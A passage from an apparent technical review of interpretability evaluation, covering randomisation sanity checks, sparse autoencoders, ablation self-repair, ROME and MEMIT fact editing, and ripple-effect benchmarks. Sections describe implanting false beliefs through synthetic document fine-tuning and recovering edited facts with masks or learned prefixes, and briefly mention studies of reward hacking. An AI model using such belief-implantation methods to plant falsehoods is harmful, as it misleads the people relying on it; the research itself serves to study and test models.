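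How the weights are randomised might also affect the outcome, though the evidence is thin. Kokhlikyan and colleagues tracked infidelity, a measure of how badly a map accounts for changes in the model's output. It rose from 2.8 to more than 12 million on Inception at one stage of the randomisation, but stayed close to zero on BERT. They suggest that random weights made Inception's output less smooth, and say that this depends on the randomisation technique, but they used only one.

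Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a flaw in the scoring. Part of the SSIM formula for two patches A and B is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If a tool outputs fresh random noise each time, the covariance is about zero. With variances of 1 and C = 0.01, this part comes to 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. The test counts low similarity as success, so a tool that ignores both the model and the picture gets a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look rather like noise, which may help to explain why they do so well. A tester can catch the noise tool by running it twice on the unedited model.

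The measures can also contradict each other. Adebayo and colleagues trained one network on clothing and another on handwritten digits, then compared their gradient maps for the same pictures of clothing. SSIM was 0.70, which suggests similar maps, but the rank correlation was 0.001.

Binder and colleagues also show that randomising the upper layers leaves part of the correct map unchanged. If the untouched lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the layers above cannot respond to it either, so the grass should score near zero before and after the edit. The edit may have even less effect in networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of one such network, ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should also have stayed similar.

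The researchers also ranked the methods by blurring patches of the picture and checking whether the patches with high scores mattered most to the prediction. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, which had done poorly under randomisation, clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients. Several of the researchers helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation, and the blurring test has weaknesses too. For example, a method that just outlined the main object in every picture might do well on it without using the network.

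### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, brought the test to language models. They used the Pythia family, with sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
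- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input and output) left in place;
- the model as it stood before its first training step;
- a control in which the trained model receives fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word never looks the same twice.

They then scored 100 features from each autoencoder automatically. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and describes the feature. Using only that description, a language model then judges whether the right tokens are marked in other passages. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

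The trained and random versions scored similarly in many settings, and for the largest model their curves overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The random models were also closer to the trained model than to the control on measures of how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work in which such scores distinguished trained from random single-layer transformers.

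The randomised and trained models had different features. In a randomised model, one feature was active on the word "small" and another on "tasks". In the trained model, a feature described as economic concepts and development was active on "Development" and "Authority". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew towards the later layers of the trained model but stayed low in the randomised models, because most of their features responded to one token or a few.

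The autoencoder's findings did change when the model's weights were randomised, and they may have been correct both times, since a random transformer does little more than carry each token's identity forward. But the score researchers use to judge those findings did not change. A feature described as "active on the word small" is easy to describe and check, so it scores highly even though the model learned nothing. The autoencoders were also refitted after the weights were randomised, and comparing their features one by one would be difficult, because autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starts also learn different features.

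### Random parts inside the autoencoder

A tester can also randomise the tool instead of the language model. In an autoencoder, the encoder decides which features are active and the decoder stores the direction each feature represents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on two language models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B, with one part fully or partly frozen at random values. They tested three versions. The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training. The frozen encoder keeps random rules for when features are active, apart from a threshold. In the soft-frozen decoder, training can adjust each direction as long as its cosine similarity to the random starting direction stays at 0.8 or more.

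They report that the random versions match full training, with 0.87 against 0.90 for automatic descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Probing here means predicting a concept, such as a text's sentiment, from the single best feature. Causal editing means changing features so that the model places Paris in Japan, say, but still says that its people speak French. No single random version achieves all of these scores, as the results for one type of autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma show:

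| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

"Match" is therefore too strong. Across layers and models, with three training runs each, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any learned direction at right angles to that point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces that 0.6 to about 0.3, but causal editing still scored 0.68.

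The causal editing scores from layer 19 of Gemma and from Llama add little evidence, because they all lie between 0.48 and 0.54. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, since the score averages success at changing one attribute with success at preserving the others.

In a separate, more damaging experiment, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some active far more often than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, mostly those active most often, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

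### Why passing says little about small edits

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a randomised network a low bar. When every weight is random, there is little in the report that clearly should stay the same, so a tool whose report changes after any disturbance passes easily. The tester also knows only that the new map should differ from the old one, not what it should show, which is why pure noise does so well. A tool that reads only the model's answers passes too, because a randomised classifier's mistakes are enough to identify it, as they were for the participants who rated the dog classifiers.

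Testing an edit to a single fact requires a much finer measurement than testing randomised weights. Suppose a tool's report has 10,000 scores and the edit should change 100 of them. If a tester averages the similarity between the reports from before and after the edit, the average falls from 1 to 0.99 for a perfect tool, but also for a tool that changes 100 of the wrong scores. It stays at 1 for a tool that changes none. Averages that distinguish a trained network from a random one are almost useless here, so the tester has to score the affected and unaffected items separately.

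*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests edits of intermediate size: randomising a single block, applying a random rotation to the activations, or using a copy of the model from partway through training. Each tests a narrower question, such as whether a finding depends on one block or was already present in the token embeddings. But the smaller the edit, the less a tester can assume about its effect. A transformer's residual stream works much like the skip connections in ResNet-34, so randomising one layer may ruin the model's answers or barely change them.

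## What do ablations, fact edits and fine-tuning change inside a model?

An edit is useful as a test only if the tester knows what it changed in the model. Testers know the most about small networks built to run a known program, less about ablation and fact editing, and the least about fine-tuning.

### Networks built to run a known program

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. In the programming language, RASP, instructions that work on each token separately become MLPs, and instructions that gather information from other tokens become attention heads. One example program calculates, at each position in a string of letters, the fraction of letters so far that are x. In the compiled network, an MLP marks each x with 1 and every other letter with 0, and an attention head averages the marks. Each variable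 has its own directions in the residual stream, so a tester knows where to find every intermediate result.

A tester can therefore make an exact edit, such as changing the program to count y instead of x and recompiling it with the same layout. This must change the MLP's weights but not the attention head's, and a circuit-discovery tool should list the same two components before and after the edit. A probe that predicts whether a letter is x should succeed on both networks, because the token embeddings identify every letter whether or not the network uses that information.

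Compiled networks look little like trained ones because most of their weights and activations are zero. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. A compressed network that sorts numbers got almost every answer right, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to those of the original. It seemed to encode each number's sorted position differently, so the program it was compiled from no longer described it exactly. Lindner and colleagues regard success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement for an interpretability tool.

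In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead train transformers to follow a known program. They run the network on one input, replace one component's activation with its value on another input, and require the output to match the program's output after the same swap. This training alone lets spare components compute part of the answer, so they also penalise the network whenever swapping a spare component's activation changes the answer. Their collection has 86 small transformers, each trained for a single task. In the example they show, the weights are distributed much like those of a normally trained network.

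They used 16 of these networks to compare five circuit-discovery tools. ACDC, which tests connections by swapping activations, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which parts to keep. An earlier comparison, on circuits mostly worked out by hand, had found no clear difference between the two. A gradient-based method called edge attribution patching did poorly, but a version using integrated gradients did about as well as ACDC. This ranking may partly reflect the benchmark itself, because the trained networks had very small gradients.

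The known circuits also hold only for certain interventions. Replacing a spare component's activation with its average doesn't change the answer, but replacing it with zero can. Before scoring a tool on these networks, a tester should check that the spare components have no effect under the kind of ablation the tool uses. If they have no effect, the tool's report should match the program component by component.

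### Ablation and self-repair

Ablating an attention head removes its contribution, but later components may make up for the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this self-repair using logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. A head's direct effect (DE) is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct token, leaving out anything it does through later components. The formula is

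self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda ablated heads one at a time in several families of models, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. For many heads in the later layers, the model showed self-repair, meaning that other components compensated for the ablation. On average this made up only part of the loss, and the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, so the model's prediction improved. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, had already found similar compensation when they ablated whole attention layers in a model recalling facts.

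Other heads do some of the repair. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the small language model GPT-2 Small relies mainly on three heads that copy "Mary" to the output. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), two later heads account for 39 per cent of the self-repair when researchers ablate those three. These two heads normally lower the score of a name that earlier heads predict, so they lower the score of "Mary" less when the three copying heads are gone.

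Some of the repair involves no other component. Before producing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's size. Ablating a head often shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more. If nothing follows the head except this rescaling, then

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

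Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. A 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for perhaps 30 per cent of self-repair.

In the example with a direct effect of 0.5, a circuit tool that measures direct effects should give the head a score of 0.5, and one that measures the effect of ablation should give it 0.2. Both scores are correct because the tools measure different effects. After the tester ablates the head, both scores should fall to about zero, and the scores of any heads that compensate should rise. Those heads are affected items even though the edit did not change their weights.

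Ablating a head can't change the activations of components in earlier layers, so a tool that describes activations must return the same report on those components. Their importance can still change, for example if the ablated head was the only one that used their output.

A tester should therefore measure the direct effects of the later components on each prompt, before and after the ablation, and only then list the affected items. Trying more than one kind of ablation also helps. Rushing and Nanda found that replacing a head's output with zero can change the scale so much that the correct token's logit rises, even though the head supported that token.

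### How ROME and MEMIT rewrite a fact

After a fact edit, a tester knows exactly which weights changed but not how the change affects the rest of the computation. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". They run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle", so that the model no longer gives that answer. They then repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring one activation to its original value. If restoring an activation brings "Seattle" back, that activation carries information about the fact.

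Meng and colleagues tested 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Restoring middle-layer activations at the last token of the subject's name strongly raised the probability of the right answer. Restoring only the MLP outputs there raised it by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They concluded that the middle-layer MLPs look up facts about the subject.

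Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), treats the second weight matrix W of one MLP as a lookup table that takes in a vector called a key and returns a vector called a value. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they need a key k* and a new value v*. The key is the vector that enters W at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over texts with different random openings. They find the value by gradient descent, searching for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" and barely changes how it continues "Space Needle is a". The edited matrix is

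Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here C describes how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*, so the Space Needle's key now returns the new value. For any other key k, the output moves by the same vector, v* − Wk*, multiplied by

(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Suppose keys have only two entries, C is the identity matrix and k* is (1, 0). A subject with the key (0, 1) is unaffected, but one with the key (0.8, 0.6) receives 80 per cent of the change. An edit can therefore spread to subjects that the model represents similarly. The added matrix has rank one, meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this property to identify the edited layer.

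MEMIT, which *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced, writes thousands of facts at once. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys and those of M₁ are the values they should return, the change to a weight matrix W₀ is

Δ = (M₁ − W₀K₁) K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The term C₀ represents the keys of facts already stored in the matrix, and giving it more weight makes the change smaller. MEMIT therefore balances the old facts against the new ones, whereas ROME makes the matrix output the new value exactly.

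MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, it uses layers 3 to 8. It works out how the residual stream at layer 8 must change to produce the new answer. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of that change, recalculates the activations, edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains, and continues until layer 8 supplies the rest, so that each layer contributes roughly a sixth of the total.

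After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one for 98.9 per cent of the edited prompts and 88.6 per cent of paraphrases. For prompts about similar subjects, which should not have changed, the true answer had the higher probability 73.7 per cent of the time, down from 83.5 per cent before the edits. ROME, which makes one edit at a time, worked well for up to ten edits in the same model but had begun to deteriorate by 32. A tester should therefore check paraphrases and similar subjects after every edit, and when using ROME should restore the original weights before the next edit.

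### A successful edit doesn't show where the fact was

If causal tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing the fact there should work best. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J got right. They edited each fact at several different layers with the editing method ROME and measured how much the edit raised the probability of the new answer. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success. Adding each fact's tracing result raised that to only 94.8 per cent.

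They then tried four editing methods on five versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing explained at most a further 3.2 per cent of the variance. The relationship was strongest when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name, a task they had designed to resemble causal tracing.

Hase and colleagues found that ROME scored above 96 per cent on average at every layer they tested except the last, although tracing placed different facts in different layers. They suggest that a change at one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream. They tested only short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion weights, so the pattern may differ for other prompts or larger models.

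Suppose a tool locates a fact at layer 18, and a ROME edit at layer 6 then changes the model's answer. The edit shows where the answer can be changed, not where the model stored the fact, so it isn't evidence against the tool. But the tester knows that the new answer depends on the edit at layer 6, because undoing the edit removes that answer. When the tester uses the tool to trace the new answer, the tool should therefore give layer 6 more weight than it did before the edit.

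### Does the old fact survive?

Engineers usually call a fact edit successful if the model gives the new answer. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for traces of the old one. They trained a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that deletes selected weights from an edited matrix, to make models prefer their original answers again. A single mask had to work for many different edits. They then applied it to edits of facts that it had not seen in training, with these results:

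| Edit | Model | Weights deleted from the edited layer's matrix | Model prefers old answer to new | Model's original top answer returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | Llama 3.2 | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen 2.5 | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Llama 3.2 | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT | Qwen 2.5 | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

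Before masking, the edited models preferred the old answer in at most 7.2 per cent of cases. The mask sets weights to zero without restoring their old values, so the old answers must come from the remaining weights. The mask cannot have stored the answers either, because it was not trained on those facts.

Holmov and colleagues also found that, in GPT-2 XL, ROME made the edited MLP's contribution to the answer about 35 times as large as normal. Later attention modules responded strongly to this signal, while later MLPs behaved much as they had before the edit. The mask removed the extra attention. Keeping the mask in place during new ROME edits reduced their success rate from 98 to 38 per cent. They conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts instead of overwriting them, which they suggest is why related facts often don't change after an edit. They also call the masked weights necessary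 for editing, but more than a third of the edits still worked without them.

Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, recovered edited models' original answers without changing the weights again. They trained a prefix of 16 vectors, which need not correspond to any words, to place before the prompt, then tested it on facts they had not used in training. Across three models and five editing methods, including MEMIT but not ROME, the prefix restored the model's original top answer for 80.07 per cent of edited facts. A prefix of ordinary text tokens restored 49.0 per cent.

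The formulas for ROME and MEMIT suggest one way this could work. An edit has its full effect only when the key resembles the one it was designed for, and a prefix can alter the key. In models edited with MEMIT, the prefix reduced the edit's contribution by 64 to 87 per cent. However, the reduction was similar for facts that the prefix failed to recover, so it can't be the whole explanation. The prefix also raised factual recall in unedited models, from 35.8 to 55.1 per cent on average, which suggests that part of its effect is to help models recall facts in general. Baser and colleagues caution that recovering an old answer does not establish that the old knowledge remains intact in any particular internal representation.

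A tool that still finds the old fact after a ROME edit may be right. Suppose a tester edits a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the tool still detects "Paris" in the middle layers. If the tool is meant to predict the model's answer, that result is wrong. If it is meant to list what the activations contain, "Rome" should appear at some layer after the edit, but "Paris" may also be there. The tester can fairly score whether "Rome" appears, but counting "Paris" as an error would assume that the edit erased it.

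An old fact may remain in the network after an edit, and this could be used to excuse any tool whose report never changes. One safeguard is to find out beforehand which old facts a mask or prefix can recover, then check whether the tool reports those facts more often than the others. If it reports both groups equally often, it may be drawing on something other than the edited model. The comparison is imperfect because a fact that one prefix fails to recover may still be in the network.

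### Fine-tuning on synthetic documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning tries to give a model a false belief by training it on many texts that take the belief for granted. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which, for example, bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They used a language model to turn the description into 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents. They then trained a LoRA adapter for Llama 3.3 70B on a mix of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages were meant to stop the model from bringing up the false fact in unrelated conversations.

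They compared the method with system prompts that asserted the false fact and with AlphaEdit, a more recent fact-editing method that was also among the five in Baser and colleagues' study. They used 24 false facts that ranged from plausible news events to claims that contradict basic science, and assessed what they call belief depth in three ways:

- **Generality:** whether the model uses the false fact in related tasks, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
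- **Robustness:** whether the model keeps to the false fact when a prompt warns that its training included something false, or when another model argues against it over four turns.
- **Internal representation:** whether the model's activations for the false fact resemble those for facts it learned in ordinary training.

AlphaEdit did poorly on generality and robustness, though it may have been at a disadvantage because Slocum and colleagues had to break each description into single-sentence edits. Prompted models used the false facts in related tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. Synthetic documents produced beliefs that usually passed both kinds of test, except for the most implausible facts. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

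The evidence from activations is harder to interpret. A standard truth probe usually classified the fine-tuned models' false facts as true and the original facts as false. It gave similar results for prompted models, even though they gave up the false facts under pressure, so passing this probe is weak evidence of a deep belief. Slocum and colleagues then implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained probes to tell false statements from true ones. These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five dated before then.

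A probe's success doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieves the implanted fact. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of that style.

Other researchers have had mixed results. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that in early experiments, implanted beliefs appeared reliably in answers to direct questions but often had no visible effect on other tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapted the belief-depth tests for models with implanted beliefs about reward hacking (scoring well on a task by cheating). The beliefs did not protect the models from the wider misbehaviour that training on such cheating can cause. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model on synthetic documents to accept facts placed in a marked part of its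 prompt. This worked better than prompting the original model, but repeated objections overturned the beliefs more easily than those implanted by standard synthetic document fine-tuning.

Neither Holmov and colleagues nor Baser and colleagues applied their recovery methods to synthetic document fine-tuning, so this method may also suppress old facts instead of replacing them. A tester cannot tell from the adapter which component holds the new belief, and so has no known answer to check a circuit tool's report against. A tool that reports what the model believes should report the new fact if the model has already passed the tests of generality and robustness for that fact. If the model has passed only direct questioning, a report that it still believes the old fact may be correct.

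The true facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted can serve as a control. Implanting one is a sham edit, a change of the same kind and size as implanting a falsehood, but one that doesn't create a false belief. In one comparison, Slocum and colleagues left the implanted true facts out of the probe's training data, and the probe then detected more of the implanted falsehoods about events from before the cutoff. Without implanted true facts for comparison, the probe could identify the falsehoods by signs that they had been implanted. An interpretability tool could also respond to signs of implanting rather than to falsehood, and a tester would notice this if the tool reported a false belief after the model was trained on documents that correctly say cakes are baked at 350°F.

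## Which other facts should change when one fact is edited?

When an engineer edits a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the tower's country should also change to Italy. The language people speak near the tower should probably become Italian. A list of the sights of Paris should no longer include the tower but should still include the Louvre. It is harder to decide what should change about the 1889 World's Fair, for which Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower. Either Rome hosted the fair or somebody moved the tower later, and the edit gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

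Researchers use the term "ripple effects" for the changes in other facts that follow from an edit to one fact. A tester needs a list of these changes, but Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, explain why a complete list is often impossible. An edit supplies a statement without a source or context, and many statements could be true in several ways. If Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. The right conclusion also depends on what the model believed before the edit. Some consequences are matters of degree. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate, for example, should change the estimated chance that it is venomous, but experts may disagree about how much.

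One response is to make "I don't know" the correct answer to questions that can't be settled. *EVEDIT* (2024) attached a description of an event to each edit, which narrows down what else could be true. A language model then wrote five related questions per edit, one of which had to be a question that the description left open.

### What follows and what the model holds

After an edit, a model's answer about a related fact may stay the same even when the edit logically implies that it should change. For example, the model may place the Eiffel Tower in Rome but still answer "France" when asked which country the tower is in. An interpretability tool is supposed to describe the model, so if the model consistently answers "France", a tool that predicts its answers should report "France". A tool that reports "Italy" is wrong about the model, even though a sensible person would draw that conclusion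 from the edit.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues compared what should change after an edit with what does change. They generated a training text of 204 million tokens about an artificial world in which some facts make others likely. For example, where a person studied affects what job they probably have. They trained a small transformer on the text and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data to calculate what a rational reader would conclude from each edit. Then they edited the transformer with a rank-one LoRA adapter. In the cases where the edit should have changed a dependent fact, the transformer learned the edited fact every time, but gave the rational answer about the dependent fact only 1 per cent of the time, down from 97 per cent before the edit. A tool that reported what ought to follow would have been wrong about this model in nearly every such case. Hase and colleagues acknowledge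 that a larger model might do better.

The implications of an edit therefore indicate where a tester should look. What the tester finds there has to come from the model.

### The six criteria of RippleEdits

The best-known collection of such implications is RippleEdits, which Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and wrote rules by hand for 54 relations, such as "sibling" and "capital", to work out which facts depend on which. In their running example, the musician Prince gets a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

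| Criterion | Example | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Nicholas Carminowe's siblings now include Prince | Yes |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Nicholas's | Yes |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) now include Nicholas | Yes |
| Subject aliasing | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson, Prince's full name, now include Nicholas | Yes |
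| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | No |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is still the same person | No |

The first four rows supply items that should change after an edit, and the last two supply items that should not. The abstract reports 5,000 edits, but the breakdown by type adds up to 4,000. Each edit has roughly 19 to 27 questions, all within two steps of the edited fact. They therefore don't test for effects on distant facts, such as whether editing the capital of France changes the model's answer about the population of Poland.

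Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and an older method called MEND, which trains a second network to adjust the gradients used for an edit. They counted only edits that had succeeded and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Average accuracy across the criteria ranged from 38 to 66 per cent. Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than changing the weights. Accuracy also depended heavily on which facts were edited. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalisation was 53.8 per cent for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 per cent for famous ones, which have more facts depending on them.

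Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 cases in which ROME edited a fact in a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights but the model then failed to give an implied fact. The model repeated its old answer in only 20.5 per cent of them. In 45 per cent it gave a non-answer such as "a mystery", and in the rest it produced a wrong answer or unrelated text. So when an implied fact fails to appear, the edit has usually disturbed the old one anyway, and a tool that reports a change there may be right.

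### What later work found

Some of the questions were too easy. In *PropMEND*, Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) counted 2,959 questions in their test set whose answers should reflect the edit, and for 1,373 of them the answer appears word for word in the edit. A model can pass those by repeating what it has just learned. Ordinary further training on the new fact raised a small Llama model's score on such questions from 11.6 to 76.0 per cent, while its score on the others fell from 9.2 to 7.8 per cent. Their method, which trains a second network specifically to spread new facts to related answers, reached 22.4 per cent on the harder questions. Some questions also concern obscure people. A model that has never known who Keir Starmer's siblings are cannot name the prime minister's siblings, however well it has learned that Starmer is prime minister.

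Removing the questions that a model could not answer beforehand solves this problem, but it also means that each editing method is graded on a different set of questions. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a correction to MEMIT seemed to lower accuracy on logical generalisation, but accuracy was identical on the few edits that had succeeded both with and without the correction. Testers who compare tools across several editing methods should use only the edits that succeeded with every method.

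Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, use a broader definition, under which a ripple effect is any unintended change to related knowledge, whether or not logic connects the facts. They measure it as a curve:

R(x) = average loss of accuracy on topics at distance x from the target

Researchers generated 352,961 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia articles at varying distances from 584 topics in biology and bioweapons, then tested eight methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. With every method, the damage was greatest close to the target and faded with distance, though some methods caused steep losses at all distances. A tester who draws the unaffected items only from remote topics will miss most of this damage, but there may be few truly unaffected items among the target's close neighbours.

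### Predicting ripple effects from gradients

If a tester could predict which facts an edit will disturb, it would be easier to decide which questions to ask. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, propose a measure called GradSim. For a fact x with question q and answer a, they compute the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to the model's weights. They do the same for a related fact y and take the cosine similarity of the two gradients:

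GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

A short calculation shows why this might work. Write P(x) and P(y) for the probabilities of the two old answers. If an edit changes the weights by a small step δ, P(y) changes by about δ · ∇P(y). Suppose the step goes against the gradient of the old answer to x, so that δ = −ε∇P(x). Then

change in P(y) ≈ −ε · |∇P(x)| · |∇P(y)| · GradSim(x, y)

If the similarity is near 1, making the old answer about x less likely also makes the old answer about y less likely, but if it is near 0, the probability of the old answer about y hardly changes. The calculation holds only for small steps along the gradient, which is not how ROME or MEMIT works, and it doesn't predict which answer will replace the old one.

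Qin and colleagues tested GradSim on RippleEdits with ROME and MEMIT. They found a correlation of up to 0.85 between GradSim and how well the edited model gave the answers implied by the edit. The points fell into two clusters, which they think correspond to successful and failed edits, so part of the correlation may come from the gap between the clusters. They found no significant correlation for facts that should stay the same.

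High similarity can also accompany wrong answers. After an edit made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", which was false under the edit. The gradients for the statement and its negation were very similar. An edited model may also answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic" when asked what language DiCaprio speaks. When the researchers edited a fact in one language and asked about it in another, similarity was close to zero and the new answer rarely carried over. GradSim is therefore better at predicting whether a change will spread than whether the result will make sense. Qin and colleagues present the link between similarity and spread as a correlation, not a cause.

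### Predicting them from activations

A gradient contains as many numbers as the model has weights, which makes GradSim impractical for thousands of facts. In *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) replace GradSim with CLaRE, which needs only a partial run of the model. They first use causal tracing to find the layers that seem to matter most for recalling facts, and choose the last of these. If no tracing results exist, they choose the layer a third of the way up the model. They then run the model on each fact's prompt up to the chosen layer and record the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name. CLaRE is the cosine similarity between two facts' recorded vectors.

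To test CLaRE, they edited three models with five methods and measured how much the outputs changed on other facts. CLaRE's scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.92 with the size of these changes, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim. They report an average improvement of 62.2 per cent, but this is an average of relative gains, which are largest where GradSim did worst. The average absolute gain in correlation is about 0.3.

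The comparison also favours CLaRE because Baser and colleagues measured the size of any change on control facts, in either direction. GradSim had succeeded in predicting whether implied answers become more likely, and Qin and colleagues had already found that it failed on facts that should not change. CLaRE's correlations do not show that it can predict which implied facts will follow an edit. Baser and colleagues also chose 1,000 pairs of facts per model to cover a wide range of changes, and correlations are usually higher in such a sample than among pairs chosen at random. For Llama 3, their layer-by-layer analysis of the same pairs gives correlations of 0.62 to 0.71 at the chosen layer, compared with 0.80 to 0.88 in the main comparison.

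Changes were mostly small when the similarity was below about 0.7 and rose sharply above it, with many exceptions. For example, "The capital of Denmark is" and "The capital of Sweden is" have a similarity of 0.88 in GPT-2 XL, but editing Denmark's capital to London changed the log-probability of "Stockholm" by only 0.07. Baser and colleagues therefore describe CLaRE as an indicator of risk.

### Why wanted and unwanted changes come together

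*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates five editing methods on GPT-J. The methods carried the edit over to an average of 62.5 per cent of the facts that should follow it, and disturbed 64.7 per cent of those that should have stayed the same.

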